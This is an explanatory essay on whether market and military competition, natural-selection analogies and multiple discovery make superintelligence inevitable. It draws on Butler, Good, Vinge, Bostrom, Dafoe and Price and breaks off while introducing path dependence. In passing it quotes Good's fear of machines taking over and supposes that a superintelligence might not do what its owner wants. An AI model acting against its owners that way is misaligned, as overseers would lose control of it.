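# Do markets and evolutionary selection make superintelligence inevitable?

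## What does it mean to call superintelligence inevitable?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain of thought. Some writers argue that it is inevitable, meaning that someone will build it whatever governments, companies or voters decide. They reason that firms and states compete, that intelligence helps them win, and that those who refuse to build smarter machines lose ground to those who do. This argument is older than the computer. It draws on the biology of natural selection and the economics of competition, and in both fields selection works only under certain conditions.

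The definition follows Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to popularise the word. Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom* gives his definition as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that no human can beat does not meet this definition, and neither does a machine that does every office job about as well as a good employee. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, does not meet it either, though many authors go from AGI to superintelligence within a sentence.

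### Selection in nature and in markets

Selection is the process by which variants that last longer or leave more copies become more common, provided that the copies inherit their traits. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave three conditions for it: individuals must differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation); those differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction in a given environment (differential success); and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited.

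Selection requires all of these conditions. If all rabbits run equally fast, there are no faster rabbits to favor. If speed makes no difference to which rabbits the foxes catch, fast rabbits have no advantage. And if the young of fast rabbits are no faster than others, the advantage isn't passed on. Intelligence is not one of the conditions, and selection spreads whatever traits happen to go with success in a particular place.

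Market selection is the same process acting on traders, firms or products through profit, loss, growth, exit and imitation. Markets clearly have variation, because firms do things differently, and differential success, because profits let a firm expand and losses eventually close it. Heredity is a looser fit, because firms have no offspring. The nearest equivalents are continuity, where a growing firm keeps its methods, and imitation, where rivals copy them. If a firm made its money by luck, or its rivals can't tell why it succeeded, this year's profits do little to predict which methods will be common next year, and the analogy with biological selection is weaker.

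### Butler, Good and Vinge

In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published, Samuel Butler argued that machine supremacy was "simply a question of time". He made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter traces a line of descent from the lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and proposes a mechanism for it. Machines do not breed, but people keep and develop the ones that serve them, so usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. Watches, for example, descend from clocks and may one day drive them extinct. People also keep adding self-regulating devices, which Butler expected to be for machines what intellect has been for the human race.

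It is hard to tell how serious Butler was. He ends the letter by urging readers to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. But later versions of the argument keep one of his points, that people do all the selecting by each picking useful machines, without anyone choosing the outcome.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, added a reason to think that the final progress to superintelligence would be fast. In a passage that Barrat reprints in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human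 intelligence far behind. On this argument, the first ultraintelligent machine is enough to bring about the rest, even without competition. Good did not think at the time that anyone should resist building one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

In a third-person autobiographical note from 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and that people cannot prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition. His longtime assistant later gave the note to Barrat.

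In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "Singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway progress that would follow. He argued that if the Singularity was possible, competition would bring it about, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it. Each advance in automation brings such a compelling advantage ("economic, military, even artistic") that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous machine. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that this appeal to competition was new. Vinge had already called the Singularity inevitable in 1983,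 but he did not base that claim on competition.

His reason doesn't fully support his claim, though. It holds if one country bans the work and another doesn't, because the second gets ahead. But if every country bans it and each can check on the others, only someone who breaks the ban could get ahead. The outcome then depends on how easily they could finish the work in secret, which Vinge does not discuss.

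### Eventual, dated and conditional inevitability

All three men expected machines to overtake people, but they meant different things by it. Butler gave no date, and his claim is one of *eventual inevitability*, meaning that the probability of the outcome approaches 1 as time passes.

*Dated inevitability* is the claim that an outcome is all but certain within a stated number of years. Good and Vinge both gave dates, but their forecasts fall short of near-certainty. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed 1978. Three years later he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superintelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. Both of Good's forecasts failed. The claim that superintelligence will arrive some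 day is hard to test because missed dates like these do not count against it.

*Conditional inevitability* is the claim that an outcome is certain if some condition holds. The best-known example is the Technological Completion Conjecture, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states roughly as follows: if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, then people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The thought behind it is that research priorities change the order in which capabilities arrive and leave the final list alone. Neglect a technology for a century, and general progress in instruments and understanding will make it so easy that "even a tiny effort" suffices, or some indirect route will lead to the same place. (The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, have since argued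 along similar lines.)

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even while other research continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence that held would be an example of the second. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail, because the conjecture already assumes that it will. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. People could know how to build a superintelligence without ever switching one on, and most discussions of inevitability don't distinguish the two.

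Fisher and Severini classify views by this difference in confidence. They call Vinge's position "strong" because he thinks the transformation is bound to come, and Bostrom's "weak" because he thinks it is likely if technological development continues and superintelligence is feasible.

### The arithmetic of "eventually"

The eventual claim sounds vague, but it has an exact form. Let h be the chance that someone builds superintelligence in a given year, supposing that nobody has done so before. If h stays constant, the chance that nobody has built it after n years is (1 − h)^n, and the chance that somebody has is:

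1 − (1 − h)^n

With h at 2% a year, this gives a probability of about 18% after 10 years, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100, and it keeps rising towards 1. The same is true of any constant h above zero, even one in a million, but a smaller h takes longer. A claim that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date requires a much higher h. For a 95% chance within ten years, h must be about 26% a year.

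The yearly chance h may change over time. If it is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on, the chance that superintelligence is never built is the infinite product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…. As long as no year's chance is 100%, that product is above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 2% and halves every ten years, because the easy ideas run out or because the institutions that prevent superintelligence grow stronger. The yearly chances then add up to about 0.30, and the chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence is about 26%.

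A falling chance, however, defeats the claim only if it falls fast enough. Suppose the chance in year t is 1/(t + 50), which also starts near 2% and shrinks towards zero. The chance that nobody has built superintelligence after n years is then 50/(n + 50), which is a half after 50 years, a tenth after 450, and approaches zero as n grows.

To call superintelligence eventually inevitable is therefore to claim that h, the yearly chance of it arriving, does not fall too quickly in the far future. Competition can keep h from falling, because somebody will try every year as long as there is an advantage to gain. But competition cannot help if superintelligence is impossible, so someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of that cannot put the total probability above 90%, however many millennia they allow.

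### From "some day" to "now"

Borretti (2026), in the essay *On Inevitability*, argues that the word "inevitable" makes it easy to draw a conclusion about the present that doesn't follow from a claim about the far future. People start by saying that in a million years the leading minds in the universe will probably not be human, and conclude that we should build superintelligent AI today. Borretti points out that everyone will die some day, but nobody treats that as a reason to die today. The essay proposes saying "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years, so that a claim such as "superintelligence is 10-inevitable" needs its own evidence.

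Borretti is right about the fallacy. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 2% a year can consistently believe that it is 87% likely within a century but 18% likely within a decade. If anything, Borretti concedes too much by allowing that almost anything will happen on a long enough timeframe, because an event may well never happen if its yearly chance shrinks fast enough.

The essay also denies that superintelligence is inevitable on any short timescale, but its argument for this is weaker. Borretti points to how concentrated the work is: in effect two companies in one city lead the field, they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward, the same few researchers move back and forth between them, and only America and China are in the race. Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" The count of two is a judgement call (the essay's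 own list of places where those researchers work includes DeepMind, which belongs to Google). Concentration also shows only that a few governments *could* stop the work, not that they will. If superintelligence is possible and the money lasts, two companies that both keep working will reach it as surely as two hundred would. The evidence does weaken Vinge's picture of a ban as hopeless, since a project of that size is much harder to hide than one that runs on a laptop.

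### Six premises

To get from competition to eventual inevitability, six things have to be true.

1. Feasibility: people can build superintelligence by a series of steps, each within reach of those who have taken the one before.
2. Advantage: each step gives its users a net edge over those who go without it, after costs and risks.
3. Selection: competition spreads whatever gives an edge, as its users grow, rivals copy them and the rest shrink or close.
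4. Funding: the builders earn or receive enough from each step to pay for the next.
5. No stopping: no actor or coalition can halt the process.
6. Time: nothing else, such as a collapse of civilisation, ends the process first.

Vinge's sentence about bans combines advantage, selection and no stopping. The first two are also central to the mechanism that the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes for states and firms.

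The argument depends on each step being profitable, because selection has no foresight and doesn't favor a step that loses money now but pays off two steps later. Good recognized this problem in a passage that Barrat quotes. He granted that building a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, since human brains are cheaper to make in the usual way, but answered that for about double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. People can foresee that payoff, and investors can fund the unprofitable step, but progress then depends on the builders' expectations, which can change.

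If a premise fails, how much of the case for inevitability remains depends on which one. If superintelligence is impossible, none of it does. Even Bostrom's conjecture would not apply, because it covers only possible technologies.

If advantage or selection fails, superintelligence may still arrive, but competition will not have made it inevitable. A government might build it for prestige, or a company out of conviction, but either could decide not to.

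A loss of funding would mostly undermine claims that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date. Work could stall for twenty years, then resume when hardware became cheaper. Only a permanent shortage of funding would undermine the claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually.

Similarly, with h at 2%, a complete ten-year halt starting today cuts the chance of superintelligence within 50 years from 64% to 55% but leaves the long-run limit at 1. To defeat the claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive, a ban must either hold permanently or make a breach less likely over time, fast enough for the yearly chances to have a finite sum. AI developers trying to agree on a slower pace in 2026 are aiming for much less than that. Still, if someone can stop the process, the argument shows only that superintelligence will come unless people prevent it, which is a much weaker claim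 than inevitability because it leaves people a choice.

Suppose that each year carries a chance h that superintelligence is built and a chance d that some catastrophe ends all such work for good. The probability that superintelligence comes first is then h/(h + d). If h is 2% and d is 0.5%, that probability is 80%, and allowing more time does not raise it.

Some people have always doubted that superintelligence is feasible, and even some who expect it have acknowledged that it might not be. Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought it "odds on" that it doesn't. Vinge granted that if single neurons compute far more than most people assume, the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and the Singularity might never come.

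The evidence of late 2026 is much more encouraging for the premise than anything those two had. Borretti says that in five years AI went from systems that could barely form a sentence to autonomous cybercrime. He also lists the methods developers used, which do look like a series of steps. From 2020 developers scaled up the basic training of their models, and from 2022 they also tuned them to follow instructions and to suit human raters. Then came synthetic training data and models that reason before they answer, and since then the main effort has gone into reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. This history suggests that the steps have been reachable so far, but it is one critic's sketch rather than a measurement, and cybercrime is a single field. Superintelligence would need a wide margin over the best people in almost everything, and nothing in the sketch comes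 near that.

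## Does competition between states and firms force technology forward?

If two of the six premises, advantage and selection, both hold, history should show that societies that turn down a useful technology eventually get into trouble. The political scientist Allan Dafoe worked this idea out in detail in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. He discussed it again in February 2025 on the 80,000 Hours podcast, by which time he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

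Technological determinism is a family of views in which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both, with little room for choice. A standard objection is that a new technology only opens a door, and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe agrees that technology opens the door, but replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". His thesis, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, is that this competition confines societies to the technologies that work best in it.

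### How the pressure works

When a new technology appears, every group can at first ignore it. Then one group becomes richer or stronger by using it. That group grows and eventually competes with its neighbours for land, trade or security. The neighbours can copy the technology or lose resources to the group that has it. Either way the technology spreads, including to people who never wanted it.

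Farming may be an example. Dafoe thinks the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. If so, history can't be explained only by what people were trying to achieve. His theory would explain why farming spread anyway, provided farming societies could take land from those that didn't farm.

Dafoe adds that selection happens at several nested levels. Two people can build whatever they like, limited mostly by their own ideas. If they want a new kind of art to be everywhere, they need money and not too much opposition from other groups. A whole way of living needs resources to sustain itself and spread, so it faces economic competition. War is the next level up, because even after centuries of peace a society eventually meets a hostile neighbour. In his thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment at the top, since a society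 can beat its rivals and still ruin the land it depends on. So people can make a choice that puts them at a disadvantage at the lower levels, but the higher levels limit how long it lasts.

Dafoe illustrates this with British electricity, citing Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain began with small local power stations under local control, which Hughes thought suited British ideas of democracy. The stations were expensive, and under the strain of war the country moved towards a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War in the 80,000 Hours interview and to the First in his paper. The paper's date fits better, since in 1926 Parliament set up the board that built the grid.

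A debate among Marxists had already produced a similar argument. The philosopher G. A. Cohen read Marx as claiming that societies tend to have whatever economic system best develops their productive power at the time. Critics asked what could make that true, since nobody picks an economic system for that reason. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism* (1990), Christopher Bertram answered that competition between societies could. A society whose economic system holds production back grows weaker than its neighbours, and either reforms or loses to them. Dafoe's explanation of technologies relies on much the same mechanism.

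### Adapting before defeat

Most governments that adopt a new technology haven't just lost a war. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, raised this point and argued that Britain, with its nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, surely doesn't design its cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe partly agreed. He said that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that this can change how selection works at the top level. But he thinks a warning about falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics in nearly every country.

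He also has a more general answer, which he calls *vicarious selection*, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel, so bad designs fail there instead of in flight. States and firms can likewise imagine what competition would do to them and change course before it happens.

This makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because its supporters can attribute a government's modernisation to competition if it follows a defeat and to fear of competition if it doesn't. Dafoe concedes that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness could explain the same events instead.

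One way around this problem is to check whether countries adopt technology faster when they face more competition. *Technological change and the international system* covers twenty important technologies over about two centuries, with more than 90,000 observations of adoption speed. Countries adopted technologies faster when power was spread among more states and slower when a few states held most of it. Changes in the concentration of power came before changes in adoption, and government policies to promote technology were associated with concerns about rising competition. This is good evidence for Dafoe's mechanism, at least for technologies that already exist. It also shows that competitive pressure varies, and the pressure would be weaker for everyone in a world with one dominant power.

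Competition between states might even end itself. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that rivalry makes weapons and wars increasingly destructive, which pushes the world towards a single state with a monopoly on organised force. If he is right, military competition can't forever keep the yearly chance of superintelligence from falling, because that competition will end. But his claim that a world state is inevitable needs as much proof as the claim that superintelligence is.

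### Tokugawa Japan

For a cleaner test, Dafoe looked for a society that had turned away from a militarily useful technology and then encountered another society that hadn't. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, he tells the story roughly like this. Japan had firearms and cannon at the start of the period. The shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country "lost the technology". Samurai stayed at the top of a feudal order, and for some two hundred years Japan sought little contact with the outside world. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived to open the country to trade. His steamships moved upwind without sails, belching black smoke, and he demonstrated the power of their guns. He said he would return in a year with more ships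 to finish the negotiations.

Different groups fought over how to respond, and fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when reformers took power in the emperor's name. The new government sent people to the West to collect books on every industrial art and used what they learned to rebuild the country. By the Second World War, Japan was fighting America and Britain for control of Asia.

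The firearms part of this story is less well supported than the rest. In his 2015 paper, Dafoe claims only that the regime "largely eliminated" guns, and he relies on *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. The historian David Howell has since written that farmers commonly kept guns to drive boar and deer off their crops. It seems safer to say that Japan restricted guns and mostly stopped improving them. Some of this apparent restraint may have come from peace, since a country with no wars to fight has little reason to pay for better guns.

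Dafoe's main point still holds. Perry's advantage was his steamships and modern cannon, which Japan could not counter. As Wiblin pointed out, the sea had protected Japan until then, and a country on the Asian steppe could never have safely fallen so far behind.

But the same pressure did not produce the same response everywhere. Qing China lost a war with Britain a decade before Perry reached Japan, yet it turned to thorough reform decades after Japan did. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan succeeded in modernising its state and China failed. The neorealist school of international relations holds that states respond to threats by building up power against them. Haym and Motin reply that states differ in their ability to adopt the practices that work best. China's eventual reform is consistent with the claim that such change is inevitable, but the decades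 of delay suggest that its timing is hard to predict.

The bigger problem is that Japan adopted machines that other people had already built. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) takes up the historian Alex Roland's distinction between one person's choice to invent a technology and other people's later choice to use it. The competition Dafoe describes acts most clearly on the second choice. Perry could force steamships on Japan because steamships existed. Nobody has a superintelligence, so nobody can use one to make the rest of the world copy it or lose.

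Competition might still lead to the first superintelligence in two ways. Rivals could copy each other's improvements in ordinary AI while the leader keeps making new ones to stay ahead, but this requires every step to benefit whoever takes it. Or builders could race because each expects somebody else to build a superintelligence, which is vicarious selection. An aircraft engineer can check a wing against wind tunnel tests and years of results, but people who expect a superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage have never observed one, and they may be wrong about what it would do for them.

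Japan's restraint didn't slow down anyone else, either, which fits Vinge's point about a ban that only one country keeps.

### Ten thousand years of weapons

A single country is weak evidence for a theory of history. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) follows military technology in 35 regions of the world, each about 100 kilometres square, over almost 10,000 years from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. It uses Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records. At 100-year intervals, the researchers recorded which society held each region (373 societies in all) and which of 46 military technologies it used. They grouped the technologies into metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications, and combined them into one score.

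They then asked what predicted a region's score a century later. The score itself was by far the best predictor, since societies mostly keep the weapons they have. Beyond that, a region tended to have a higher score if:

- it had iron weapons and mounted warriors
- the population of the whole world was larger
- it lay close to the Silk Routes, the trade network across Eurasia
- people in militarily advanced societies spoke related languages
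- its farmland was more productive, though this effect was weaker and didn't survive every check.

Neither the size of a society nor the sophistication of its government made a detectable difference. Being close to advanced regions didn't help either, once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Arabia, for instance, had no large state in the early first millennium CE, but it adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as trade brought it into contact with the Persian and Roman empires.

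This seems to support Dafoe's argument. If a society's weapons depend on the network it belongs to and hardly at all on its own institutions, its rulers don't seem to have had much choice. Turchin and colleagues think iron and cavalry set off arms races, in which a new weapon pushed the people within its reach to find a defence and often to adopt the weapon too. World population fits another theory, that more people means more inventors.

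But the study can't show that competition caused the technological advances. Turchin and colleagues did not measure warfare directly, and they leave that to future research. The Silk Routes carried craftsmen and ideas as well as armies, and a ruler can buy a better bow without feeling threatened. World population is the same for every region in a given century and mostly goes up, so its apparent effect may be due to anything else that rose worldwide over those millennia.

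The score also counts a weapon the same way whether a society invented it, copied it or had it brought by a conqueror. This is sensible for studying how weapons spread, but it means that the study, like the Japanese case, provides little evidence about whether competition produces technologies that nobody has made before. The general trend was upwards, but some regions lost technologies for a time.

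### Determinists and constructivists

Dafoe was reviving an unpopular position. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several writers had described technology almost as a power in its own right. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, the drive for whatever works most efficiently, and thought it put people under so much pressure that their choices were barely their own. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about autonomous technology, but he also worried that societies drift on a sea of unintended consequences. That is a different worry, because drift has no particular direction.

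In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that machines change history by changing the material conditions in which people live. But he thought this was mainly true of one period, when capitalism had freed technical change and society had barely begun to build the means of controlling it. On that view, technological determinism could stop being true if those controls grew stronger, so someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable has to believe they will stay too weak to prevent it.

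Later sociologists looked much more closely at how inventions happen. In 1984, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as their main example. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s thrilling, but many women and older riders found it dangerous. Engineers first offered the air-filled tyre as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists weren't interested in it until they saw how fast it was. No single design was best for everyone, so the modern bicycle was shaped by disagreement between groups who wanted different things. This account is an example of constructivism, the view that social groups and their choices determine which technologies people develop and what form they take.

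Constructivists made "technological determinist" almost an insult. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) lists the usual criticisms, that the view is reductionist, ahistorical and simplistic, and responds that it comes in at least four types. When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a leading constructivist department, people told him that nobody serious held the view.

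He told 80,000 Hours that the two sides are looking at different scales. Researchers who study meetings, workshops and letters find people making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that hardly anyone seems able to change. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some see wind making ripples, others see rocks making splashes, and an eccentric notices that the water rises whenever the Moon is overhead. The first two groups are right about ripples and splashes, but they would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's influence just because nobody can yet explain it. Military and economic competition is supposed to be the missing explanation for the long-run trends.

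This division by scale is fair for bicycles and empires, but superintelligence is hard to place. Whether anyone ever builds it is a question on the scale of centuries, where Dafoe expects competition to prevail. But a handful of companies are building the most capable systems, and decisions there look much more like the meetings and workshops that constructivists describe. Dafoe seems to agree. Earlier in the same interview, he explains that he joined DeepMind because a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals at pivotal moments in history. Those individuals could well change when superintelligence arrives and how safe it is, even if he is right that they can't prevent it.

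### Can anyone say in advance what will win?

Dafoe's thesis is that competition favours whatever is functional. If "functional" only means "whatever won", the thesis is true by definition and predicts nothing.

Biologists have faced the same complaint about "survival of the fittest". Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, thinks the complaint is mistaken, because fitness is a tendency that exists before the result and helps to explain it, just as a die is loaded before anyone throws it. But he adds that the idea isn't much use until someone can say what raises fitness in a particular environment. Biologists usually can, because they know that animals need to find food, avoid predators and mate. They also recognize that a trait may have spread by chance.

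Some of Dafoe's examples pass this test easily. A naval officer in 1850 could have listed what made a steamship better than a sailing ship without waiting to see who won, and an accountant could have compared the cost of local power stations with that of a grid. Guns in Japan are a harder case. Any sensible list of military advantages drawn up in 1603 would have included guns, yet the Tokugawa neglected them and still held power for over two centuries, because no rival with better guns arrived. Whether a technology is functional therefore depends on who the competitors are and whether they can reach you.

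Competition also favours different forms of government in different surroundings. According to *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems*, international competition produces large, decentralised empires in low-density systems of states and large, centralised states in high-density ones, provided that independence is worth having. So even if competition selects the most effective state, we can't predict what form that state will take without knowing its surroundings.

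Broad technologies are even harder to predict. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that the most profound military changes come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, more than from particular weapons. These technologies have so many uses that nobody could have listed the important ones at the start.

Buyers of today's AI can often compare speed, cost and error rates before committing, as the naval officer did. Competition should spread systems that do well on these measures, much as it spread steamships. Perry's ships went where he ordered them to go, but a superintelligence might not do what its owner wants, and it would give its owner a similar advantage only as long as it did.

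## Is the order of invention fixed in advance?

Competition can spread steamships only after somebody has built the first one. In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, argue that people discover technologies more than they design them, and that humanity will develop roughly the same ones in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put up barriers.

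This goes further than Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, under which research priorities can change the order in which capabilities arrive. That order can affect how safe people are. People are safer if engineers learn to defend computer networks before, rather than after, anyone builds an AI that can break into them, even though both technologies arrive either way.

### The tech tree

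The essay starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a room with electricity before someone could generate it. Barnett and colleagues call this network of dependencies a tech tree, a term used in strategy games.

They then argue that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. People also often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations with no contact also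 develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, although the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

The dependencies alone leave the order quite open. In the essay's own examples, lenses must come before telescopes, and generators before electric light. These two rules exclude 18 of the 24 possible orders for the four inventions. In the remaining six, electric light may come before or after the telescope. To get from a tree of dependencies to a single order, Barnett and colleagues must also rely on economic incentives.

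GPT-4 is also weak evidence that inventions arrive promptly, because it is a single case chosen from the technologies that did arrive. A fair test would also include the technologies that became possible but that nobody made, which are much harder to list.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, adds in *Technocalvinism* that the AI boom depended on some unusual choices. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, when keeping it secret might have earned more. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with donors who expected no return. Drago thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that general AI would never arrive without them.

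### Multiple discovery

When two or more people independently make the same invention or discovery, sociologists call it a multiple. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961, according to the technology writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton thought multiples were normal in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

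Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggests that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues concentrate on the first condition and expect profit to attract enough investigators. But funding, fashion and law also affect which problems researchers turn to.

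The best-known popular version of this idea is in *What Technology Wants* (2010) by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*. He thinks that once a technology's prerequisites exist, its general form is inevitable but the particular version is not. In his view, somebody was going to make an electric light bulb, but it didn't have to be Edison's version. The more exactly an invention is specified, the fewer people are close to making it. Kelly illustrates this with an example from the computer designer Danny Hillis, in which thousands of people may have the same idea, perhaps a tenth of them see how it could work, and a tenth of those work out the details.

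How inventions are described also affects how many multiples are counted. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) defines a multiple as two or more people independently arriving at a *similar* theory or invention, and almost any two things are similar if described loosely enough. For example, more people invented "a machine that carries speech along a wire" than invented any particular telephone.

### A thousand apples

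A simple model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, suggests that discoveries aren't necessarily inevitable even if multiples are common. A thousand ripe apples hang on a tree, and a thousand blindfolded people each reach up and grab one at random. Each apple is a discovery whose prerequisites exist. If two people grab the same apple, that is a multiple.

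The chance that exactly k people grab a given apple is close to e⁻¹/k!, which statisticians call a Poisson distribution. That gives these expected numbers:

| People grabbing the apple | Apples |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

Of the 632 apples that somebody grabs, 264 (42%) are multiples. Yet more than a third of the ripe apples stay on the tree. So multiples can be common even when many possible discoveries go unmade, and we can't learn from the example of Bell and Gray which discoveries nobody made that year.

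The result changes if people keep trying. After five such rounds, the share of apples never grabbed is about 0.368⁵, or 0.7%, which is seven apples. A constant yearly chance of building superintelligence compounds in the same way. Price's model therefore supports eventual discovery much better than prompt discovery, and it doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which could be a year or a century. It also assumes that the apples exist.

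The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model on the lists of discoveries by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that a Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in how often two, three or more people made the same discovery. He concluded that many discoveries are never made, and that scientific and technical progress is largely indeterminate. In a later test with 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

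The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Discoveries that never happened can't be counted, so Simonton had to estimate their number by extending a curve fitted to the ones that did. The simple model also assumes that every potential discovery is equally likely to be made, but researchers don't search at random.

*How common is independent discovery?*, a review by Matt Clancy for his innovation newsletter New Things Under the Sun, provides better data on how often researchers duplicate each other. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but their answers suggest that the risk of being beaten on any single project was only about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every new protein model in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. In Price's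 orchard, a rate that low would mean that only about 60 people reached for the thousand apples and about 940 apples went unpicked.

Clancy calculates that if an idea's discoverer gives up and the chance of somebody else publishing it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. Patents may be duplicated even less often. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, report that up to one in twenty American patents in the nineteenth century were involved in disputes between inventors claiming the same invention, and that the rate has since fallen by more than 98%. They think inventors began working on more varied ideas as the frontier of knowledge became harder to reach. If so, the telephone and aluminium smelting date from a period when inventors were unusually likely to be working on the same ideas.

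But superintelligence is more important than an idea picked at random, and Clancy finds that important problems attract far more people. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, a figure he uses for illustration, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years falls to 12%. He concludes that many other people could make science's central discoveries if the original discoverers didn't, but that few could replace the discoverers of minor ideas.

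Several rich companies are now openly trying to build superintelligence, so if it is within reach, one company's withdrawal probably wouldn't leave it undiscovered for long. This is the best support that research on multiples gives to Mechanize. But it applies only to goals that people already recognise. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to go undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, and a necessary step towards superintelligence could be one of them.

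### When early luck lasts

In Price's model, bad luck in one round does no lasting harm, because the apple is still there in the next. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how early luck can instead decide the outcome permanently, an effect economists call path dependence. His model applies to technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people adopt them, because makers learn to improve them or because users benefit from having the same thing.

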